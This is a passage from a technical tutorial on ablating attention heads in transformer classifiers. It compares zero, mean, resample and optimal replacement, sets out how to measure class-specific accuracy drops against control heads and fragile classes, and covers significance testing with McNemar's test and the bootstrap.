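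The remedy is to give every class the same weight in the average, or to draw the donor texts for resampling equally from all classes. Even a balanced mean is not always neutral. Suppose a head in the four-class news model adds 2 to the Science score on Science texts and nothing on the rest. Replacing its output with the balanced mean of 0.5 lowers the Science score by 1.5 on Science texts and raises it by 0.5 on all others, so the model may misclassify some of the others as Science. Replacing the output with zeros would show this head's effect more accurately, since it removes the full 2 from Science texts and leaves the other texts unchanged.

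### Averages within a class and across positions

Using a separate mean for each class does not avoid the problem. This method replaces the head's output on A texts with its average over A texts, and likewise for B. In the example above, every A text would then receive 2 and every B text −2, exactly as in the intact model, so the class drop would be zero even though the head's whole function is to tell A from B.

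Splitting the varying part once more shows why. If $\mu_c$ is the average output over texts of class $c$, then for a text of that class

$$z(x) = \mu + (\mu_c - \mu) + \varepsilon(x).$$

The middle term is the difference between the class average and the overall average, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is how the text differs from others of its class. Replacing the output with $\mu$ removes both terms. Replacing it with $\mu_c$ removes only $\varepsilon(x)$ and keeps the class difference, which is usually what the analyst wanted to remove. Inserting $\mu_c$ also requires the text's true label, so the ablated model receives label information that the intact model lacked. Recall can even rise, because a Science text for which the head gave a misleading output now gets the typical Science output. Li and Janson define a total ablation as one that inserts a value statistically independent of the input. A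 within-class mean fails this condition, so it would count as a partial ablation.

A head may also write something quite different at [CLS] from what it writes at ordinary words. Suppose it adds a constant 1.5 to the Science score through [CLS] and writes nothing at the other 199 positions of a 200-token text. An average over all positions contains only $1.5/200 = 0.0075$ of that offset. Inserting this average at [CLS] is practically the same as inserting zero, so mean ablation produces the same misleading drop of 28.6 points. The analyst should therefore compute a separate mean at [CLS] and exclude padding when averaging over other positions. Park and colleagues likewise recommend a reference set whose texts match the test inputs in token position and structure. In news texts of different lengths, position 57 has no fixed meaning, so one mean for [CLS], one for [SEP] and one for all words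 may be the best available compromise.

### Searching for the best constant

Optimal ablation removes the choice between zero and mean by making the constant the solution of an optimisation problem. In Li and Janson's notation, $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $X$ and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is its prediction when component $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$. The constant is

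$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two predictions differ. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with all the model's weights frozen.

They prove that no other total ablation gives a smaller average loss. If a method inserts a random value independent of the input, as resampling does, its average loss is an average over the losses of the constants it might insert. No constant has a lower average loss than $a^*$, so the method can't either. They therefore argue that any loss above this minimum must come from spoofing, since $a^*$ contains no more information about the particular input than zero does.

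They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block by several methods. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If all the excess loss under the three older methods is spoofing, most of what they measured on this task was an effect of the inserted value rather than of removing the component's information.

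The low loss is not evidence for optimal ablation, because the optimisation selects for it. A comparison with counterfactual ablation gives more independent support. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which preserves everything about the sentence except the information the task needs. The component ranking from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeros. The choice between zero and mean therefore affected which components looked important, as well as how important they looked. News texts have no equivalent of swapping the names, because no small edit turns a science story into an otherwise identical sports story.

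Optimal ablation has the same weakness as the mean in a class-by-class analysis. If 90% of the texts belong to A, their losses dominate the average, and the best constant will reduce the loss on A even if it increases the loss on B. The analyst again needs to weight the classes equally, and should fit $a^*$ on texts outside the test set. A fitted constant can also compensate for other faults of the ablated model, for example by raising the scores of classes that the model most often scores too low, which helps the model more than the head's absence ordinarily would.

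### How much the choice matters in trained models

The largest gap between zeros and other replacements comes from a study of tokens, not heads. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) examined registers, extra learned tokens that some image transformers process alongside the image patches. They replaced the whole vector at each of the four register positions after every block, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained a linear classifier on the model's features to sort images into 1,000 classes. Besides zeros, they tried each layer's mean over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and registers from other images.

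| Register replacement | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers | Accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers of other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Zeroing lowered performance by up to 36.6 points, while all three plausible replacements kept it within about 1 point of the intact model's. Larger versions of both models showed the same pattern. Parodi and colleagues also measured how much the attention patterns differed from the intact model's. Under zeroing, the difference grew from layer to layer and reached 0.177 in the last layer of DINOv3 (0 means identical patterns), compared with only 0.001 under mean replacement. This fits the explanation that zeros set off a cascade of unfamiliar states, rather than just removing information.

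When Parodi and colleagues replaced the [CLS] vector instead of the registers in the same experiments, accuracy fell to 0.1% under both zero and mean ablation, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The classifier reads from [CLS], so it cannot distinguish images when that vector is the same for all of them. Mean ablation therefore does not always preserve performance. It did so for the registers because the model did not need their image-specific content for these tasks.

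The result only partly applies to attention heads. Zeroing a register repeatedly erases the entire residual stream at that position, whereas zeroing a head removes one of many terms from a sum. Even for tokens, zeroing isn't always harmful, since zeroing four random patches lowered the smaller models' scores by at most about 1 point.

An informal 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, shows that the choice of replacement can reverse the apparent effect of removing a single head. The tester looked for the head behind an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drives it, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. When the tester removed a different head, a second feature fell by about 30% under both methods. The test covered one layer of one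 model, did not include resampling, and measured feature activation rather than predictions.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama made a broader comparison in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), with much less dramatic results. Across the whole model, they replaced a random 50% of the individual numbers in the head outputs, at the input of the output projection. They tested zero, mean and resample ablation, as well as "peak ablation", which replaces each number with its most frequent value. Peak ablation suits numbers whose values form two separate clusters, because the mean falls between them.

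| Replacement for 50% of the numbers | RoBERTa (hidden words) | ViT (image classes) | Mistral 7B (next word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 80.3% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 52.6% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 51.1% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.0% |
| Resample, best version | 24.8% | 39.3% | 27.0% |

The first three replacements gave similar results. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these numbers vary symmetrically around zero, so their mean and most frequent value are both close to zero. In such a model the constant part is small, and the choice of replacement matters little on average. However, a minority of the numbers were centred elsewhere, and a head that relies on them could still behave very differently under zero and mean ablation.

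The poor results from resampling are weak evidence about resample ablation in the usual sense, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the inserted values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, not from other inputs of the same kind. The resulting values may be further from ordinary data than zeros are. Even with suitable inputs, resampling should do more damage than inserting the mean, since it doubles the average squared disturbance.

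### Where zeros give the right answer

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a case of near agreement in whole heads. They searched the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those behind its mathematical ability. To do so they zeroed random groups of heads, measured accuracy on school maths problems and used a regression to estimate each head's share of the losses. Removing the top five heads had these effects, in percentage points with standard deviations over repeated runs:

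| Replacement | School maths problems | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between runs. Since mean ablation keeps the constant part of the heads' output, most of the damage must come from losing the part that varies with the problem. This makes the result for the maths heads considerably more convincing than it would be with zeroing alone. The heads were selected by zeroing, which may explain why the losses under zeroing are slightly larger.

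The comparison covers only those five heads. Bair and colleagues also identified "universal heads", whose removal harms many abilities at once. Zeroing one of them, head 31 of the first layer, lowered performance on programming tasks by 47.0 points and on general tasks by 13.2. This head attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-text token, which has the same vector in every text at the first layer, so most of the head's output is probably constant. Without a mean ablation, one can't tell whether the model depends on the part of that output that varies with the text or only on the constant part.

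Park and colleagues replaced head outputs with zeros because they wanted to know whether language models trained in step-by-step reasoning still solve problems when certain heads are switched off completely. They argue that substituting a head's average output would leave part of its contribution in place. They also doubt that a suitable average exists for mathematical prompts, which differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on competition problems, mean ablation of five "reasoning heads" lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the original model. Because the method barely separated the two groups, they chose zeros and claimed only that the heads are necessary in the sense tested by complete removal.

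The argument from the question is sound, and it applies directly to anyone who plans to delete heads from a working model. The pilot is a weaker reason, because the two groups may matter equally. If they do, a method that separates them is responding to something else, such as the size of their constant parts. Park and colleagues' results with zeros do not rule this out. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads associated with general-knowledge questions reduced the score to 0 on all four reasoning and science benchmarks, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a specific ability. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding heads raised the score on one of those benchmarks from 40 to 50.

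### Which replacement answers which question

Running both zero and mean ablation takes little extra work and often narrows down the explanation. If both lower performance on a class by a similar amount, the class depends on the part of the head's output that varies between texts. If only mean ablation lowers it, the reference set is suspect, because its mean may be pushing texts of that class towards another class.

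A drop that appears only under zero ablation could reflect a constant offset or a breakdown in later layers. To distinguish them, the analyst can insert $t\mu$ and lower $t$ in steps from 1 (mean ablation) to 0 (zero ablation). In the constant-offset example, the average Science margin falls in a straight line, by $1.5(1-t)$. In the feed-forward example, the margin does not change until the unit switches on, and then it bends. A sudden bend is a good reason to distrust the result at $t = 0$, though a straight line does not rule out every kind of disturbance.

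| Question | Replacement | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if someone deletes the head and adjusts nothing else? | Zero | The drop includes lost constants and unfamiliar states in later layers |
| Does this class depend on how the head's output varies between texts? | Mean over a class-balanced set, separate at [CLS] | The mean may lie between the values that the head really takes |
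| Does the prediction depend on the head's output coming from this particular text? | Resample from a class-balanced set, averaged over several draws | The inserted output may conflict with the rest of the text |
| How well can the rest of the model do with a fixed value in the head's place? | Optimal | The constant favours common classes unless each has equal weight |
| Does the class depend on differences between its own texts? | Mean within the class | Class information stays in place, and the method uses the true label |

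Setting the output of head 4 in layer 9 to zero can't show on its own whether the head supplies something specific to science news. The analyst should repeat the test using the head's mean output over equal numbers of World, Sport, Business and Science texts instead of zeros. If the 16.8-point drop shrinks to almost nothing, the model's Science predictions needed the head's constant output, or broke down without it, but hardly depended on how the head responded to each text.

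## Measuring the effect on each class and reading the accuracy drops

With the hook in place and the replacement chosen, the analyst can fill in a table of class drops,

$$D(h,c) = R_0(c) - R_h(c),$$

where $R_0(c)$ is the intact model's recall on class $c$ and $R_h(c)$ its recall without head $h$. For the news classifier, the table has 144 heads down the side and four classes across the top. A negative entry means that the class gained recall.

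Every entry is a net change that combines texts the model newly gets wrong with texts it newly gets right. The net loss of 42 Science texts without head 4 of layer 9 could mean that 42 became wrong and none became right, or that 60 became wrong and 18 became right. Saving the four class scores for every text in every run shows which happened and takes only 580,000 numbers. Most of the checks below also need those scores.

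Removing a head can sharply lower a class's recall even if the head has no special link to that class. Removing some heads lowers recall for every class, and some classes lose recall whichever head the analyst removes.

### Why overall accuracy hides class effects

The drop in overall accuracy is the average of the per-class drops, weighted by class size. In a test set with 365 equally sized classes, a class that loses all its correct predictions lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

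Zhou and colleagues used this fact to settle a dispute about image classifiers. Earlier work had found that removing units that respond mainly to one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units, and had concluded that studying such units might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues measured how much removing each unit lowered accuracy on every class, and took the largest drop. In the last convolutional layer of their place classifier, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units the largest class drop was over 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More selective units tended to have a greater maximum class drop and a smaller effect on overall accuracy, so both sides of the dispute had measured correctly.

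Each class's accuracy drop is measured on 200 test images, so the largest of 365 drops will look sizeable from noise even for an unremarkable unit. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's representation at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all the units, and removed these coordinates one at a time. The largest class drops were smaller than for real units, which is decent evidence that the class effects belong to the units themselves. They also removed units in sequence, always taking the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units lowered it by almost nothing. That comparison favors the chosen units, because the search selected them for how much their removal reduced accuracy.

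Training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, greatly reduced the largest drops in class accuracy in the layer where they applied it. They concluded that dropout had scattered the class information across units. BERT's training also uses dropout, so small drops in class accuracy from ablating single heads are weak evidence that a layer lacks information about the classes.

With only four classes, overall accuracy hides less. The 16.8-point drop on Science still shrinks to 4.7 points in the average.

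### Specificity, with and without control heads

The specificity of head $h$ for class $c$ is its drop on that class minus its average drop on the other classes:

$$S(h,c) = D(h,c) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} D(h,c'),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For head 4 of layer 9 and Science, it is $16.8 - (0.8 + 0.0 + 1.2)/3 = 16.1$ points. A head that costs every class 10 points has a specificity of zero for all of them.

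*Balancing Act* (2023), a paper on pruning, uses a closely related measure called the accuracy gap, which is a group's drop in accuracy minus the drop over the whole dataset. When all classes have the same size, the accuracy gap is $(C-1)/C$ times the specificity, because the overall drop includes the class in question. Head 4 has an accuracy gap of 12.1 points for Science. The two measures rank heads in the same order for a given class, but their values are not interchangeable when there are few classes.

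Specificity corrects for heads that damage everything. It does not correct for classes that suffer from every removal, so the analyst also computes it for matched controls, which are heads from the same layer ablated in the same way, and subtracts their average. Suppose removing a head costs Science 12 points and the other classes 2 on average:

| | Drop on Science | Average drop on other classes | Specificity for Science |
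|---|---|---|---|
| Head under study | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Control heads, average | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only 2 points of the drop are specific to this head. Without the controls, the analyst would have reported a strong "Science head" in a layer where removing almost any head lowers Science accuracy by 9 points. The next section covers how to choose the controls and how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

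Huang made the same double comparison between two tasks instead of two classes. Removing each of the five most important heads for word copying lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units). This was only 0.139 nats more than the effect on simple sums, so about two-thirds of the drop also appeared on a task without copying. For random heads, the difference between the tasks averaged 0.011 nats. In a larger rerun on the same model, the difference for the selected heads shrank to 0.056 nats, but on DistilGPT2 it was 0.492 for the selected heads and 0.023 for random heads.

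The effect on each class can be measured by subtracting recalls or by dividing each recall by overall accuracy, and the two methods can disagree. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes whose recall falls from 90% to 70% and from 70% to 50%. Both lose 20 points, so the specificity is zero. But overall accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, so the stronger class's recall rises from 1.125 to 1.167 times overall accuracy while the weaker class's falls from 0.875 to 0.833 times, and the gap widens by this measure. Both measures are valid, but an analyst who tries both and reports the more striking result will find more class-specific heads than there are.

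### Fragile classes

Consider a head that adds 1 to the score of the correct class for every text, whatever its class. Removing it lowers every margin by 1. No head could treat the classes more equally. If the margins within a class follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the class drop is

$$\Phi(m) - \Phi(m-1),$$

which is the share of the class's texts whose margin lay between 0 and 1 before the removal.

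| Mean margin of the class | Recall, intact | Recall, head removed | Class drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34.1 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.1 |

The same damage lowers accuracy by about 2 points for a class with a mean margin of 3 and by 34 points for a class with a mean margin of 1. If three classes have a mean margin of 3 and the fourth has 1, the head's specificity for the fourth is 32 points.

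Subtracting the specificity of control heads removes this confound completely only if the controls do as much damage as the head under study. Suppose the controls lower every margin by 0.5 instead of 1. The fragile class then loses 15.0 points and the others lose 0.5, so the controls' specificity is 14.5. Subtracting that from the head's 32 leaves 17.5 points that seem particular to the head, even though it differs from the controls only in lowering every margin by twice as much.

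Comparing margins solves the problem here. The average margin falls by 1 in all four classes, so specificity measured in margins is zero for both the head and the controls. An analyst who prefers to count errors can instead compare texts that had similar margins before the removal. For example, among texts with margins between 0.5 and 1, the analyst can check whether the removal causes errors on a larger share of Science texts than of Business texts. If the shares are similar in every such band, the class with the larger accuracy drop lost more only because it had more texts near the boundary.

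Recall alone is enough for a rough version of this check on the news example. If the margins in every class have standard deviation 1, a fall from 88.0% to 71.2% on Science corresponds to a loss of 0.62 in margin. The same loss would have lowered recall by 15.3 points on Business, 13.5 on World and 6.3 on Sport. The actual drops were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.0 points. Equal damage to all classes therefore cannot explain the result unless Science margins are concentrated just above zero and Business margins are not, a possibility the saved scores could confirm or rule out.

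### What pruning studies found about fragile classes

Most of the evidence on unequal damage comes from pruning, which usually removes individual weights instead of heads. This evidence is relevant to head ablation because zeroing a head's output has exactly the same effect as setting that head's block of $W_O$ to zero, which is pruning without retraining.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers from scratch on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each level of pruning. For each class, they tested whether recall minus overall accuracy differed between the pruned and unpruned models.

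| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Each test used a threshold of 0.05, so chance alone would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes. The 68 classes flagged at the lowest pruning level are therefore little evidence of an effect, but the 637 at the highest level are far more than chance would produce. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. On CIFAR-10, pruning significantly affected at most two of the ten classes.

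They also looked at single images whose most common prediction differed between the pruned and unpruned models. The unpruned models already did badly on these images, with 39.8% accuracy on those that changed at 90% pruning, against 76.8% on the whole test set. People who inspected a sample judged that 43.6% of these images required a choice between closely similar categories and that 20.1% had a wrong or inadequate label. Both figures were 8.9% for the other images. This fits the margin explanation, since the predictions that change are mostly those that were doubtful beforehand.

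Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, gave a mathematical reason. If pruning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the increase in average loss for a group $a$ of examples satisfies

$$E(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 + O(\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3).$$

The change $\Delta\theta$ is the same for all groups, but the gradient of the loss on a group's examples, $g_a$, and the largest curvature of that loss, $\lambda(H_a)$, differ between groups. Training brings the overall gradient close to zero, but a small group can keep a large gradient because it contributes little to the total. For a two-class classifier, Tran and colleagues showed that the bound on the curvature contains the term $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability. This term is 0.25 for a text at the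 decision boundary and about 0.01 for one classified with 99% confidence.

The formula limits how much a group can lose but does not predict how much it will lose, and its last term may not be small for a large change such as removing a whole head. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. In a network that classified face photographs by ethnicity, the largest group, with 42% of the images, kept its accuracy and even gained some at high levels of pruning. The smallest group, with 7%, started with much lower accuracy and lost far more. The accuracy results are averages over ten repetitions.

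Pruning does not always hurt the weakest class most. Good and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of model and dataset, using datasets with equal numbers of examples per class. Heavy pruning tended to widen the accuracy gap between strong and weak classes, but mild pruning tended to narrow it. Removing one head in 144 is probably closer to mild pruning. An analyst therefore can't assume that removing any head would hurt the class with the lowest recall, and has to measure how removing control heads affects that class. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) fits a regression that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, its size and its complexity. Fitting the same regression to the drops caused by removing control heads would give an expected drop for each class, which can be compared with the drop caused by removing the head under study.

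Two studies from 2026 show that fragility explains only part of the damage to particular classes. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) examined small networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic from tables of measurements. Most of the damage to particular classes was avoidable and came from the pruning recipe, which removed weights layer by layer. A smaller part seemed to come from pruning itself. These networks are very different from text classifiers, but the result shows that the same classes may suffer under every removal because every removal shares a faulty method.

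Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that the damage from removing a model's weights depended on which weights were missing. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang identified a circuit, a limited set of internal activations that still reproduces an image transformer's decisions about the class when every other activation is set to its average value. Zhang then removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining and put a few percent of them back. The removal cut recall on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in that class's own circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in the class's own circuit reversed 93% of the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or chosen at random reversed at most 42%.

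If a class's loss depended only on how close its images were to the decision boundary, the source of the restored weights should have mattered much less. The 42% suggests that there was also considerable general damage, which almost any restored weights help repair. With 50 test images per class, one image changes recall by 2 points, so the results for single classes are less certain than the totals.

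### When the model starts to favour one class

Removing a head can make the model more inclined to give a certain label to any text. The recall of that class then rises and the recall of its neighbours falls. Take another head in the news classifier whose removal adds a constant to the Business score. The intact model's predictions are:

| True class | World | Sport | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
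| World | 230 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Sport | 3 | 244 | 2 | 1 |
| Business | 12 | 2 | 225 | 11 |
| Science | 11 | 1 | 18 | 220 |

With the head removed, texts move only into the Business column:

| True class | World | Sport | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 212 | 3 | 31 | 4 |
| Sport | 2 | 240 | 7 | 1 |
| Business | 4 | 1 | 241 | 4 |
| Science | 7 | 1 | 62 | 180 |

The class drops are 7.2 points for World, 1.6 for Sport, −6.4 for Business and 16.0 for Science. The specificity for Science is 15.2 points, nearly the same as that of head 4 in layer 9. Yet the removal did not change the Science scores. Accuracy fell most for Science because Business was a close second to Science on many Science texts.

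Precision, the share of the texts given a label that really belong to that class, exposes the shift:

| Class | Recall, intact → removed | Precision, intact → removed |
|---|---|---|
| World | 92.0% → 84.8% | 89.8% → 94.2% |
| Sport | 97.6% → 96.0% | 97.2% → 98.0% |
| Business | 90.0% → 96.4% | 88.2% → 70.7% |
| Science | 88.0% → 72.0% | 92.4% → 95.2% |

Business gains recall and loses precision, and the other classes do the opposite. If the model had become worse at telling Science from Business, it would have mislabeled texts from each class as the other, and both classes would have tended to lose precision.

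A second check uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one class ranks above a randomly chosen text of another. For Science and Business, the analyst ranks the texts of both classes by the Science score minus the Business score. Adding a constant to the Business score lowers this difference equally for every text, so the order and the AUC stay the same. Ranking by the Science score alone is less safe, because a removal that raises all four scores of one text by 2 moves it up the ranking without changing its label or predicted probabilities.

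The most direct check is to let the model correct the shift. The analyst freezes everything else and fits one constant $b_c$ per class, so that the model predicts the class with the highest $s_c + b_c$. Fitting should use labelled texts outside the test set, with the same mix of classes, and the intact model should get the same treatment for a fair comparison. In the constructed example, a negative constant for Business undoes the whole effect and Science recall returns to 88.0%. If Science recovers only because the new constants take texts away from Business, the model really has lost some of its ability to separate the two. (Refitting the entire classification layer is a stronger intervention with another purpose, which comes later.)

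Mean ablation prevents the simplest kind of shift, the loss of a constant offset described in the previous section, but a skewed reference set or the response of later layers can still shift the scores. A lost offset in the Science score cannot fully explain the results for head 4 of layer 9, because World and Business also had net losses, of two and three texts respectively.

Extreme shifts are easy to recognise from the results for each class. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports 41.67% accuracy on a three-class image dataset with only 192 training examples. This equals the share of the most common class in the test set. Average recall across the classes was exactly one third, as it must be when a model gives every image the same label, because it scores 100% on one class and 0% on the other two.

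A shift in predictions toward a class can also look like a repair of that class. Besides restoring circuits, Zhang tried restoring weights chosen by their gradients for a class. Some of these choices made the model predict that class for images of other classes 60 to 88 percentage points more often. Someone measuring only recall on that class would have counted this as a success.

A real head's effect on predictions is not always a constant shift. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied a model that sorted 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. They replaced four heads that seemed to carry information about gender with their mean outputs. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.30% to 64.72%, but recall rose by 7.6 points on doctors and fell by 5.4 on nurses. Someone who looked only at the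 drops would call these "nurse heads" and miss the gain on doctors.

The predictions tell a different story:

| True doctors | Labelled doctor, intact → removed | Labelled nurse, intact → removed |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.2% → 38.3% | 39.4% → 36.7% |
| Women | 13.4% → 29.6% | 78.2% → 55.3% |

The heads had made the model more likely to label pictures of women "nurse", which also raised recall on actual nurses. Because predictions for male doctors barely changed, a constant added for "nurse" would describe the heads' effect poorly, and new class constants could not reproduce the result. The finding depends on the breakdown by gender, which a table of heads and classes does not contain. Yasser and colleagues also removed random heads from the same layers and found an average overall accuracy of 64.16%. Their comparison covers overall accuracy and gender bias but not individual occupations,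 so it does not show how much recall on nurses would fall if any four heads were removed.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of measure

In the table of margins above, the drops in recall are small at both ends. When a class has a mean margin of 3, almost all its texts have large enough margins to stay correctly classified after ablation. When the mean margin is −2, the model was already getting nearly all the class's texts wrong. A class with a recall of zero can't lose any, so every head will look irrelevant to it.

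Huang's two tasks illustrate both limits in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Accuracy | Average log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 99.5% | −0.83 nats |
| Simple sums | 0.0% | −7.44 nats |

Accuracy on the sums is already 0.0%, so it cannot show any harm. Accuracy on copying can fall, but only if the damage is large enough to make another word the most likely. The log-probability can show smaller effects. A value of −0.83 means a typical probability of 44% for the correct word, which is usually enough to rank first among tens of thousands of alternatives. Losing 0.412 nats, the average effect of the five selected heads, would reduce it to about 29%, and the word might well still rank first. DistilGPT2 also scored 0.0% on the sums but only 90.0% on copying, so both models were at the floor on the sums, but only the larger one was near the ceiling on copying.

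In a classifier with few classes, log-probability has a ceiling of its own. With two classes, the log-probability of the correct class is $-\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a text with margin $m$. Lowering the margin by 1 has these effects:

| Margin before → after | Log-probability lost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 → 4 | 0.011 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.078 |
| 1 → 0 | 0.380 |
| −3 → −4 | 0.970 |

The same damage lowers log-probability almost five times as much for a text with margin 1 as for a text with margin 3. Using log-probability therefore removes the floor but keeps much of the fragile-class confound, so it is a poor measure for comparing a secure class with a fragile one. It works well for comparing heads on the same class, and for language models, where the correct word has a whole vocabulary of alternatives.

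Margins have no floor or ceiling, so they are the better choice for comparing classes, but they depend on the overall scale of the scores. If removing a head multiplies all four scores by 0.8, no prediction changes, but a class with a mean margin of 5 loses 1 and a class with a mean margin of 1 loses only 0.2. The removal then seems to affect the first class more, only because its margin was larger to begin with. Layer normalisation makes such changes of scale quite likely.

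The scale of a model's scores can increase while its accuracy falls. Further fine-tuning Zhang's intact image transformer, without pruning, raised its average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 but lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%. Dividing all the scores of the further fine-tuned model by 1.62 removed about three-quarters of the difference between its predicted probabilities and those of the original model. An analyst can likewise fit one number that brings an ablated classifier's scores back to the intact model's scale before comparing margins class by class.

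Recall is the right measure of how many texts the model would mislabel, for instance if someone plans to delete the head from a working system. The change in margin should be the main evidence for whether a head matters more to Science than to Business, with the drop in each class's recall reported beside it. If the margins fall equally but only Science loses recall, the class was fragile. If the Science margin falls much more than the others even after rescaling, and new class constants do not restore it, the effect is selective, which recall alone could not have shown.

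## Separating a real effect from chance and from general damage

Every class drop in the analyst's table comes from one sample of texts and one fine-tuned model. Other texts or another fine-tuning run would have given different numbers. The analyst also usually notices the reported drop because it was the largest of hundreds.

### How noisy one cell is

Suppose that removing some head from the news classifier makes 9 of the 250 Science texts newly wrong and 3 newly right. The class drop is $(9-3)/250 = 2.4$ points. This number is exact for these texts, but the analyst wants to know about science news in general. If $b$ of $n$ texts become wrong and $c$ become right, the standard error of the drop (roughly, its typical distance from the value over all such texts) is

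$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{250}\sqrt{12 - \frac{36}{250}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors each way, is −0.3 to 5.1 points. Treating the two recalls as coming from different texts would give a standard error of 3.0 points, because that calculation ignores how many texts keep their label.

McNemar's exact test uses only the 12 texts that changed. If the removal had no effect on recall in general, each of these texts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The probability of nine or more changing in a given direction would then be 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.15, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven.

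The same net drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many texts changed:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Class drop (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 24 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.50 |

If texts kept changing at the rate in the middle row, the analyst would need about 1,800 Science texts to narrow the interval to plus or minus one point.

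The paired bootstrap gives similar intervals without a formula. The analyst randomly draws 250 texts from the 250 Science texts, allowing repeats, and keeps each text's two predictions together. The analyst repeats this 2,000 times, calculates the drop each time, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%, which leaves an interval from about −0.4 to 5.2 points. The main advantage over McNemar's test is that the same procedure works for margins, specificity and the difference between a head and its controls. Both methods assume that the texts are independent. If several texts are copies of one agency report, the analyst should resample them as a group.

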